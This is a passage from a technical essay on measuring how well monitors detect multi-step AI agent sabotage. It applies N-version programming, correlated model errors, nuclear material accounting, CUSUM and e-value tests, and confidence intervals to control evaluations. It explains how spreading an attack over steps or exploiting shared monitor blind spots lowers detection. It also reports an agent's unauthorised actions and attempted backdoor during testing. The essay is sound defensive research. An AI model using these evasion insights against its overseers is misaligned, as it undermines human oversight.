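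- **Too little testing.** The 200 tests were a final screen, after the students had done their own testing. A separate study also found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures.
- **Small scale.** The specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in an experiment by Avizienis. Knight and Leveson argued that both programs were tiny by industrial standards, and that the longer specification prescribed so much of the design that it left less room for diversity.
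- **Different results elsewhere.** Avizienis had found few identical faults in his own programs. But different faults can still cause failures on the same input, and his published results included no test for independence.

The strongest reply is a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected independence. One of the critics was among its researchers. The objection about scale is harder to dismiss, and Knight and Leveson themselves limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied.

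Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%. Littlewood and colleagues caution that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs, so the lower average does not guarantee that a particular group will be more reliable. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software requires.

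Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification, three programming languages and 23 models, and 48 programs passed the initial screen. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed.

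*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader test, in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement.

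### Do language models share blind spots?

A developer might hope that monitors from different AI companies will miss different things. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much different models' errors overlap. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. They also had 20 models rate how well the CV matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

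When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. After allowing for other factors, models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies, so replacing two monitors with better ones may reduce their misses but make the remaining misses overlap more.

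A calculation for monitors needs the chance that one monitor misses an attack step given that the other has missed it. These percentages can't be used directly for that, because Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A monitor that either raises an alarm or doesn't has only one way to miss a step, so two monitors that both miss it always agree.

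*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models in its pool were wrong on about 3% of questions. On the harder of its two question sets, this was six times the rate implied by the average correlation between pairs of models. On the other set it was 30 times, though the paper describes that figure as overstated. Testing monitors two at a time may therefore miss a blind spot that they all share.

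Other recent studies also found that errors overlap heavily:

- **Legal questions.** *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
- **Forecasts.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical between people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.
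- **Rough numerical estimates.** In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.59.

The last of these studies expresses the overlap as an effective number of independent estimates. If n estimates have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them is as useful as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 30 estimates and a correlation of 0.591, the result is 1.65. Adding more estimates can't raise it above 1/0.591, or 1.69. The formula applies to averages rather than alarms, but it shows how quickly extra estimates become less useful when their errors are correlated.

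At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. This suggests that investigating an alarm from any one monitor could catch much more than requiring a majority vote, though reviewers would also receive every monitor's false alarms. The models' errors were still far from independent. If 15 independent models were each right only 60% of the time, all of them would be wrong on about one question in a million, not 1.6% of questions.

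Choosing a monitor from another company doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the larger of two Alibaba Qwen models made errors more similar to those of a Google Gemma model than to those of the smaller Qwen model. The study compared only a few combinations, but the research on numerical estimates also found no clear difference in error similarity between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families.

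None of these studies tested whether monitors miss the same steps of an attack. A red team could measure this by giving two monitors the same steps. If each missed 20 out of 100 and their misses were independent, they would share about four misses. If they shared 12, the second monitor would catch only eight of the 20 steps the first had missed, or 40% instead of 80%.

### Giving no credit to a barrier already defeated

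When analysts can't measure dependence, they can make a cautious assumption about it. Sandia's Outsider program, which calculates the chance of interrupting intruders at a nuclear site, includes such an assumption for thieves who leave the way they came in. Snell and Bingham explain that if the intruders used force or stealth to cross a barrier on the way in, the program treats all of that barrier's safeguards as disabled by the intruders, so the barrier provides no detection or delay on the way out.

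Similarly, the program assumes that intruders who got past a badge check or search by deceit on the way in can defeat the same check on the way out. Snell and Bingham call this assumption conservative and say that future versions might change it.

In THERP's terms, Outsider's rule assumes complete dependence for a repeated barrier. If a door has a 50% chance of detecting an intruder in each direction, the intruder passes it twice unnoticed 25% of the time if the detections are independent, but 50% of the time under Outsider's rule.

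The same rule would change the estimate for an AI agent's attack. Suppose one monitor examines three of the five steps, a different monitor examines the other two, and each step has a 20% chance of being detected. If only each monitor's first check counts, the chance that the attack goes unnoticed is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, instead of the 33% from counting all five checks. This still assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent.

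A tester who knows each step's overall detection chance, but not how the steps depend on one another, can only put bounds on the probability that the monitor misses every step. That probability can't exceed the smallest of the steps' overall miss chances. For five steps with a 20% detection chance each, it could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It would be 0% if the monitor caught a different fifth of attacks at each step.

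The cautious rule may substantially underestimate good safeguards. A broken door might make guards more alert, and a monitor that misses a suspicious action might catch it when the agent repeats it. Testers can start with the 64% or 80% figure and lower it if later checks catch attacks that earlier ones missed in complete attack runs.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

A more general objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, applies to any argument that multiplies a long chain of probabilities. His example in *the multiple stage fallacy* is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a probability of 50%, which implies a 1.6% chance of passing all six. After Trump had passed four, Silver's estimates for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning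 the nomination, while prediction markets implied 74%.

Yudkowsky's main criticism is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes him as saying that a forecaster considering a later stage must assume that every earlier stage has already succeeded. A candidate who has passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, just as an attack that has passed four checks is probably harder to notice than average.

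People may also hesitate to give any stage a very high probability. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that the market's price could have reflected an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Anyone who refuses to use such numbers because they look overconfident can make almost any event seem unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. In the example with invisible attacks, the correct miss chance at the fifth step is 95%. A tester who used 80% because 95% seemed too extreme would overestimate the safeguards.

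Defenders of multiplication reply that the formula is a mathematical identity, so any error comes from the inputs. That's true, but it doesn't make the inputs easier to estimate. The Silver example is weak evidence that such forecasts are usually too low, because Yudkowsky chose one striking case, and a single election can't show whether a probability was correct.

Testers can check for one form of the fallacy by dividing a step into two. If the step has a 20% chance of detection, the two halves together should still have a 20% chance, or about 10.6% each if they are equal. An analyst who gives each half 20% lowers the calculated chance of a miss from 80% to 64%, even though neither the attack nor the monitor has changed.

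Assuming independence makes the defences look too strong when the steps in a chain share a weakness. It can have the opposite effect when an event could happen in many ways, as the title of *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. Suppose an analyst lists 20 routes to the same harm and gives each a 5% chance of success. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 64%. But if they all depend on the same weakness in the safeguards, that chance could be as low as 5%, and assuming independence would make the defences look too weak.

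## Should a monitor judge single steps or the whole record?

A monitor that judges each step separately can raise a false alarm at any step. If it flags 1% of harmless steps, and its false alarms are independent, it flags 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%, of harmless 50-step runs and 87% of harmless 200-step runs. If the false alarms cluster in certain runs, the monitor flags fewer runs but tends to raise several alarms in each.

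To flag only 5% of harmless 50-step runs, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per step. Raising the alarm threshold would achieve this, but the monitor would miss more attacks. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that attack steps score 2 points higher on average than harmless ones. Lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% per step would then reduce the share of attack steps flagged from 37% to 14%, and the share of four-step attacks caught from 84% to 45%.

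A monitor can add up the scores from all the steps and compare the total with one threshold at the end, instead of judging each step separately. Many slightly suspicious steps can then trigger an alarm together, but the monitor may miss one very suspicious step among dozens of ordinary ones. Nuclear inspectors faced the same choice when deciding how often to check a plant's stock of plutonium.

### Frequent balances or one overall balance

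Material accounting compares the amount of material a plant should have with the amount inspectors find. A plant that starts the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 108 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. The cause could be theft or measurement error, so inspectors raise an alarm only if the gap exceeds a threshold.

Inspectors can draw up such a balance once a year or every few days. Frequent balances make earlier detection possible, but they can reduce the chance of detecting a loss at all. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) explains that supporters of frequent balances had hoped for both earlier and more reliable detection, since measurement errors in a large plant can hide a substantial theft.

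Suppose nine periods have independent measurement errors, each with a standard deviation of one unit. A thief takes three units in total, and the inspector accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over all nine periods.

- **One overall test.** Independent errors partly cancel, so the total of the nine balances has a standard deviation of √9, or 3. The inspector raises an alarm if the total exceeds 1.645 × 3, or 4.9 units. With three units missing, this happens 26% of the time.
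- **Nine separate tests.** Each test can have a false alarm rate of only 1 − 0.95^(1/9), or 0.57%, which requires a threshold of 2.53 units in each period.

The total is the same however the thief divides the loss, but the result of the separate tests depends on the division:

| How the thief takes three units | Overall test | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| One third of a unit in each of nine periods | 26% | 12% |
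| One unit in each of three periods | 26% | 20% |
| One and a half units in each of two periods | 26% | 31% |
| All three units in one period | 26% | 69% |

For example, an inspector who knew the thief would take everything in the fourth period could ignore the other eight and detect the loss 91% of the time. Testing each period separately detects it less often because the 5% allowance for false alarms has to be split among all the periods in which a theft might have happened.

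The overall test does even better on real balances, because errors in measuring the stock between periods can cancel completely. If inspectors overestimate the stock at the end of March by 5 kg, March appears to have 5 kg too much and April 5 kg too little. The overall balance doesn't use the end-of-March measurement, so the error doesn't affect it.

### The best guaranteed chance of detection

An inspector who doesn't know how a thief will divide the loss can still ask which test does best against the worst division. Avenhaus and Zamir give the answer in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (1994), and the survey *Inspection Games* by Avenhaus and colleagues treats the same problem as one of its main models. The best guarantee comes from the overall test, with a detection probability of:

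P(detection) = Φ(M/σ − z)

M is the total loss and σ is the standard deviation of the overall balance. The probability that a harmless balance exceeds z standard deviations is the accepted false alarm rate, so z is 1.645 for a rate of 5%. Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. In the example, M and σ are both 3, which gives Φ(−0.645), or 26%.

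The proof for nine equal periods has two parts:

1. The overall test detects the loss 26% of the time under every division, so the inspector can guarantee at least 26%.
2. If the thief divides the loss equally, no test with the same false alarm rate can do better. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test against a known division gives each balance a weight that reflects the loss expected in that period and the error of measurement. With equal losses and equal errors, all the weights are equal, so the best test is the total.

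When errors differ between periods, the thief does best by taking more in the periods with larger errors. If two independent periods have standard deviations of 1 and 2, their variances are 1 and 4, so the best split is a fifth of the material in the first period and four fifths in the second.

The theorem assumes that the thief needs a fixed amount, gains nothing from taking more, and plans in advance how to divide the theft. It also assumes that measurement errors are normally distributed and that the inspector knows their size and how they are related. Finally, it assumes that the time of detection doesn't matter, so the inspector decides only at the end.

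### Page's cumulative-sum test

The statistician E. S. Page published a compromise between single tests and one overall test in 1954, for use in quality control. It keeps a running total but discards evidence from periods in which nothing seemed wrong:

1. Start the total at zero.
2. After each period, express the balance in standard deviations and add it to the total.
3. Subtract a fixed reference value, k.
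4. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a decision value, h.

In symbols, if x is the latest reading, the new total is:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − k)

The next table shows the test with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Period | Reading | Total after the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
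| 6 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 5.6 (alarm) |

No single reading reaches three standard deviations, a common threshold for single tests, but the run of high readings triggers an alarm in the eighth period. An ordinary total would also grow during these periods, but if it had started 100 harmless periods earlier, its standard deviation would exceed 10 and an increase of 7.8 would not stand out.

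The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* shows where the reference value comes from. Suppose that harmless readings average 0, readings during a theft average δ, and both have a standard deviation of 1. For a reading x, the logarithm of the ratio between its likelihood under theft and its likelihood under normal operation is δ(x − δ/2). This is negative on average when nothing is wrong and positive on average during a theft, so subtracting δ/2 from each reading makes the total drift down in harmless periods and up during a theft. A reference value of k = 0.5 therefore tunes the test to a shift of one standard deviation.

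Page chose zero as the lower limit by intuition, and mathematicians later proved it was the best choice. They assumed independent readings with known distributions before and after the change.

Most repeated tests, including Page's, will raise a false alarm sooner or later, so engineers compare them by how long they take, on average, to raise an alarm. The statistics software company JMP gives these figures for a test of single readings and for Page's test with the same k and h as above:

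| Shift in standard deviations | Single readings | Page's test |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 periods | 465 periods |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Page's test has fewer false alarms here than testing single readings, and it detects a small, lasting shift about four times sooner. For shifts above about 2.5 standard deviations, testing single readings is slightly quicker. In *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (2015), Burr, Hamada and colleagues call Page's test arguably the most versatile for nuclear accounting, provided analysts first remove the correlations between balances.

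### A comparison over 60 periods

The 1985 report by Avenhaus and colleagues compared tests on a model plant that processes 1,000 tonnes of nuclear fuel a year. Inspectors drew up a balance every five working days for 60 periods, with an overall false alarm rate of about 5%. The table shows the chance of detecting several kinds of loss.

| Loss of plutonium | Single balances | Page's test | Running total |
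|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg over 40 periods in a row, from the 11th | 25% | 96% | 7% |
| 50 kg in two blocks of six periods | Over 99% | Over 99% | 9% |
| 50 kg in eight periods, five periods apart | 62% | 95% | 6% |
| 500 kg spread evenly over all 60 periods | 22% | 26% | 90% |

The running total did badly on the 50 kg losses because the plant's instruments had constant errors. An instrument that always reads slightly high adds the same error to every balance, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling. The overall balance had a standard deviation of 154 kg. Recalibrating the instruments after each period would have reduced it to about 21 kg.

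For the single balances and Page's test, the analysts used earlier balances to predict each new one and tested only the difference. This removes most of a constant instrument error, but also most of a constant theft. When a 50 kg loss began in the first period and lasted 40 periods, Page's test detected it almost every time, but showed little sign of it until the theft stopped and the balances changed.

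No test was best for every pattern. The report recommends combining a test based on the total with one based on the corrected balances, but not running every available test at once, because there would be too many false alarms. The chance that either of two tests raises a false alarm is at most the sum of their separate chances. In the nine-period example, an inspector could therefore allow a 2.5% chance of a false alarm for the overall test and 2.5% for the separate tests. The combination would detect an evenly spread loss at least 17% of the time and a loss in a single period at least 60% of the time. The best test for each pattern would detect 26% and 69%, but the inspector would have to guess the pattern to choose it.

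Burr and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they monitored 14 streams of data from a simulated plant. Testing the highest of the 14 results worked better for a loss from one place, while testing their average worked better for a loss spread across the plant.

Even the best test can't make up for poor measurements. In another of their examples, a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and its balance has a standard deviation of 0.3% of that, or 24 kg. To be detected 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, a loss has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 79 kg, which is about ten times the 8 kg that inspectors regard as a significant quantity.

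### Testing an agent's run after every step

Recent methods can test an AI agent's run after every step without letting false alarms accumulate. In *E-valuator* (Sadhuka et al., 2025), a verifier scores the agent's work so far after each step. The method then calculates how many times more likely that sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. To keep false alarms below 5% of successful runs, it raises an alarm only if this ratio exceeds 20 (1/0.05).

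This works because the ratio has an average of 1 at every step of a successful run. A quantity that is never negative and has an average of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. Ville's inequality extends this limit to the highest value the ratio ever reaches, however long the run lasts.

For example, if each new score is twice as likely in a failed run, given the earlier scores, the ratio doubles at every step. Starting from 1, it reaches 32 after five steps and triggers an alarm. But if a long harmless start has reduced the ratio to 0.001, triggering an alarm takes 15 such steps. Page's test avoids this delay by resetting the total, but it can't limit the chance of a false alarm over an endless run.

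In practice, developers have to estimate the two distributions of scores from past runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that a threshold set with separate calibration data can detect more failures than the strict threshold of 20. However, the guarantee is weaker because an unlucky calibration sample can produce too many false alarms. *Learn then Bet* (2026) designs the monitor's training around the later decision, so that the monitor learns a signal suited to detecting problems during a run.

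*E-valuator* distinguishes correct results from incorrect ones, which is different from detecting sabotage. To detect sabotage, it would need runs from a red team to show how attacks score. If real attacks score differently from the red team's, the monitor may miss them, but the limit on false alarms still holds because it depends only on the scores of harmless runs. Harmless runs are much easier to collect, although a limit measured on one kind of work may not hold for another.

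### What carries over to agent records

Constant errors are a problem for suspicion scores, as they are for plutonium measurements. If the scores of 50 harmless steps vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of about 7. Now suppose that unusual but legitimate work also shifts every score in a run by the same amount, and that this shift has a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs. The standard deviation of the total rises to about 26. An attack that adds 15 points would be much easier to detect in the first case, where it adds about two standard deviations, than in the second, where it adds about 0.6. Comparing each step with earlier steps in the same run would remove the shift, but it could also hide an agent that acted suspiciously from the start.

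Accumulating scores also makes the chance of detecting an attack step depend on the steps before it. Suppose each attack step adds 2 points to a total, other steps add nothing, and the alarm threshold is 5. The detection chance is then zero at the first two attack steps and 100% at the third. An evaluation that showed the monitor each step alone would find a zero chance of detection for all three.

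The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to suspicion scores, because they don't measure a physical quantity. A thief who needs 3 kg of plutonium has to leave the inventory 3 kg short, however many visits the theft takes. An attack on a computer system has no fixed total of suspicion, since another route to the same harm may produce lower scores. Inspectors can also measure an instrument's errors by weighing a sample of known mass, but there is no sample with a known amount of suspicion to test a monitor against.

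Adding scores also ignores how steps relate to one another. In the embezzler's firm, registering a supplier and paying an invoice are both normal. Paying a supplier that has never delivered anything is suspicious, but a colleague can see this only by comparing several entries.

Suppose an attack always needs two actions, each of which also occurs in 10% of harmless runs, independently of the other. A monitor that flags every run containing either action would flag 19% of harmless runs. If it flagged only runs containing both, it would flag 1% of harmless runs and still catch every attack. No threshold for single actions can achieve this, so a monitor that reads the whole record may catch attacks whose steps all look harmless in isolation. But it might miss a detail in a long record that it would have detected in a single action.

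### How long to wait for more evidence

More evidence makes detection more reliable, but the attack continues while the evidence accumulates. As *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* puts it, inspectors can't have the most sensitive and the most timely detection at once. Suppose a thief takes one unit in every period, and each balance again has an independent error with a standard deviation of one unit. If the inspector makes a single decision with a 5% false alarm rate, waiting has the following effect:

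| Decision after | Loss so far | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 1 unit | 26% |
| 4 periods | 4 units | 64% |
| 9 periods | 9 units | 91% |
| 16 periods | 16 units | 99% |

If five units were enough to build a weapon, the 91% chance after nine periods would be useless, and the inspector should decide after four. An inspector who makes only one decision should make it at the last point when there is still time to respond to an alarm.

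Avenhaus and Zamir also analysed a two-period game in which the inspector receives an extra penalty for early losses. In one set of results, they raised this penalty from 5% to 60% of the penalty for an undetected theft, and the inspector's alarm threshold in the first period fell by almost half. The thief could partly avoid the earlier alarms by taking more later, and took 32% of the material in the first period instead of 50%. The earlier alarms raised the overall false alarm rate from 8% to 11%, while the chance of missing the theft hardly changed, at about 60%.

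Early checks aren't always worth their false alarms. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes a case where a thorough inspection at the end of the year always finds a violation, and less reliable interim inspections can only find it sooner. If the penalty exceeds anything the inspected party could gain, the final inspection is enough to deter violations, and interim ones would only add false alarms. This argument doesn't apply to control evaluations, because they assume the agent will attempt sabotage regardless of the penalty.

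A developer can combine the two designs. A single-step alarm with a strict threshold can run throughout the task and respond to blatant attempts. The monitor can also judge the whole record before any action that would be hard to reverse, when it has the most evidence it can get while the harm is still preventable. False alarms from both tests have to count toward a single limit.

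## How precisely can the step probabilities be measured?

Even a large set of test runs provides few observations of an attack's later steps. In the earlier five-step example, the monitor detects 20% of the attempts that reach each step, and another 8% fail undetected. If a red team makes 100 attempts, only about 27 reach the fifth step.

| Step | Attempts that reach it | Detected there | Measured detection chance | 95% interval |
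|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 3 | 52 | 10 | 19% | 10% to 33% |
| 5 | 27 | 5 | 19% | 6% to 38% |

An attempt that ends at the second step provides no information about the fifth. With a better monitor, fewer attempts reach the later steps. If the monitor detected half of the remaining attempts at each step, only about six in 100 would reach the fifth, even if the attacker made no mistakes.

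Testers could let the agent continue after an alarm and record which later steps the monitor flags. But attacks that the monitor has already flagged may be easier to notice, so including them could make the monitor look better than it is.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of agents on long security tasks. In one task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed to obtain something it needed later, which made it seem bad at the reuse step. Results from each checkpoint revealed the earlier failure. In another task, agents rarely reached the branch that the researchers wanted to compare.

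### Exact intervals and the rule of three

The intervals in the table are exact binomial intervals, also known as Clopper–Pearson intervals. If a monitor detects x of n attempts, the two ends of the interval are:

- **Lower end:** the detection chance at which x or more detections would occur 2.5% of the time.
- **Upper end:** the detection chance at which x or fewer detections would occur 2.5% of the time.

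If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true detection chance.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a simpler formula for large samples. For a rate p measured over n attempts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). It measures how much the estimate would typically vary between repeated experiments. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of p. For five detections in 27 attempts, this gives 4% to 33%, while the exact interval is 6% to 38%.

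The simpler formula fails completely when a monitor misses nothing, because the standard error is then zero. The exact method still works. If the true miss chance is p, the monitor has a (1 − p)^n chance of missing none of n attack steps. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss chance that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a monitor has no misses in 60 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 4.9%. For n trials without a miss, the limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of steps therefore takes about 300 trials without a miss, and showing fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single miss in 60 trials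 would raise the limit from 4.9% to about 8%.

### How errors grow in a product

Multiplying the miss chances increases the uncertainty. Measuring a miss chance of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 trials. The table shows the remaining uncertainty if the same estimate applies to every step of an attack.

| Steps | Unnoticed if the miss chance is 0.75 | Unnoticed if it is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
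| 1 | 75% | 85% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |
| 10 | 6% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 4% |

For five steps, the higher figure is almost twice the lower one. For twenty steps, it is about 12 times as high.

If testers measure each step separately, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Let mᵢ be the miss chance at step i, dᵢ the detection chance and nᵢ the number of trials. When the trials are independent and there are enough of them, the standard error of the product P is approximately:

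(standard error of P / P)² = d₁/(m₁n₁) + d₂/(m₂n₂) + … + dₖ/(mₖnₖ)

With 250 trials and a miss chance of 80% at each of five steps, the 95% interval for the chance of missing the whole attack is about 29% to 38%. This is narrower than the 24% to 44% in the table because the testers ran five times as many trials. If they knew that all five steps had the same miss chance, they could combine the 1,250 trials into one estimate, but the interval would be almost the same.

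A more cautious method calculates a 99% confidence upper limit on the chance of a miss at each of the five steps, then multiplies the limits. Each limit has at most a 1% chance of being too low, so all five hold with at least 95% confidence. If the monitor misses 80 of 100 trials at each step, this method gives an upper limit of about 54% on the chance of missing the whole attack, while the approximate formula gives 39%. The cautious limit is higher because it allows for all five estimates being too low at once.

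The formula also implies that, if every trial takes the same resources, the number of trials at each step should be proportional to √(d/m), so the strongest checks should be tested most. The earlier attack, with four checks at 5% and one at 90%, goes unnoticed about 8% of the time. Dividing 500 trials equally gives a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%, while using about 380 of them on the strong check narrows it to between 6% and 11%. The strong check's miss chance is only 10%, so an error of a few percentage points there changes the product a great deal.

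### Testing whole attacks or separate steps

Testers can avoid multiplying step probabilities by running whole attacks and counting how many go unnoticed. If 33 of 100 attacks go unnoticed, the exact 95% confidence interval for the probability that an attack goes unnoticed is 24% to 43%.

Multiplying the step estimates from those same runs would add nothing. Suppose the attacker made no mistakes, and 80 attempts got past the first step, 64 past the second, 51 past the third, 41 past the fourth and 33 past the fifth. The product of the measured miss chances is then:

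80/100 × 64/80 × 51/64 × 41/51 × 33/41 = 33/100

Everything except the first and last numbers cancels, so the result is the same as the direct count. It also has the same uncertainty.

Separate estimates for each step become useful when testers can start the agent partway through an attack. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method of this kind, which Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2024 to estimate whether agents could complete dangerous tasks. Testers divide a task into ordered milestones, set up the situation at the start of each one and run the agent from there a few times.

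Testing steps separately has the greatest advantage over running whole attacks when attacks rarely succeed. With ten steps and a 50% miss chance at each, about one attack in 1,000 goes unnoticed. An attempt lasts about two steps on average, so 200 whole attempts involve roughly as many steps as 400 single-step trials. The 200 attempts would probably include no unnoticed attack, and the rule of three would then give only a 95% upper limit of 1.5% on the rate. With 40 trials at each of the ten steps, the 95% interval would be about 0.04% to 0.26%.

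This extra precision depends on the prepared situations being realistic. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a "clean sheet", a record in which every trial fails. If the agent fails all 40 attempts at a whole four-step task, its chance of completing the task could still be as high as 8.8% at 97.5% confidence, because (1 − 0.088)^40 is 0.025.

Suppose the testers instead run ten trials from the start of each of the four steps, and all 40 fail. For any given probability of 40 failures, the product of the four steps' success chances is highest when those chances are equal. Each could then be as high as 8.8%, so the limit for the whole task is 0.088^4, or 0.006%. This is almost 1,500 times lower than the limit from 40 whole attempts.

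The difference comes entirely from assuming that an agent that has completed the earlier steps has no better chance at the next step than the agents that started from the prepared situation. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the trials can't test it. It would be false if a monitor had a blind spot for one kind of attack. If the same blind spot covered all four steps, the correct limit would again be 8.8%.

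The limit also depends on how many attempts the agent gets and how much progress it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many single-step attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task could exceed 1%, given that it had no successes in testing. If a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the answer is at least 169. The agent needs four successes in a row, and 169 attempts include 166 places where such a sequence could start, each with a 0.006% chance.

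If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the test result with no successes allows only ten attempts. The agent then needs four successes, not necessarily in a row. If each attempt has an 8.8% chance of success, the agent has a 0.8% chance of getting all four within ten attempts and a 1.2% chance within eleven. A control evaluation therefore needs to specify whether the developer would shut the agent down after an alarm or let it try again.

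Testing whole attacks works better when a reasonable share of them go unnoticed, because the count includes any effect of one step on the next. If unnoticed attacks are too rare to count, or the developer wants to know which check to improve, step trials are more useful. Testers can also use whole attacks to check the step estimates. If the estimates imply that 3% of attacks go unnoticed through the first five steps, but 10 out of 100 whole attacks do, then probably either the situations prepared for the step trials are unrealistic or misses at different steps tend to occur together.

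### Why repeated runs of one task are not independent

The calculations so far treat every trial as independent evidence about attacks in general. Sixty runs of the same attack don't meet this condition. If the monitor detects all sixty, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its chance of missing that attack, but it might still miss every run of a different attack.

Testing too few kinds of attack can easily miss a monitor's blind spot. If a monitor can't detect the attack in 5% of scenarios, a test of 20 randomly chosen scenarios has a 36% chance of including none of them. Repeating each chosen scenario more times doesn't reduce that chance.

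The same problem affects the error bars. Suppose a test has n scenarios with K runs of each. Let V be the variance between scenarios in the true chance that an attack goes unnoticed, and W the average variance between runs of the same scenario. The standard error of the overall result is then:

√((V + W/K) / n)

More runs per scenario reduce only the second term. The table assumes that 33% of attacks go unnoticed on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between scenarios. Each row has 1,000 runs.

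| Scenarios | Runs of each | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | ±9 percentage points |
| 100 | 10 | ±5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | ±3 |

A tester who treated all 1,000 runs as independent would report a margin of ±3 points in every case. With 20 scenarios, the margin would stay at about ±9 points even with unlimited runs. The ±3-point margin would be correct only if the tester wanted to know the monitor's performance on exactly those 20 scenarios, but a hostile agent could attempt others.

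Miller found the same effect in ordinary AI tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Allowing for this clustering tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. Miller also calculated the benefit of having a model answer each question several times. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

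Events within one run can also be closely related. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 test runs, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The actions came from only 10 of the runs, and one agent took most of them, so AISI warned against reading them as 19 independent breaches. Counting runs instead of actions gives a rate of 8%, with an exact confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. This interval may still be too narrow because the runs all used the same type of exercise.

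### Recent guidance on error bars

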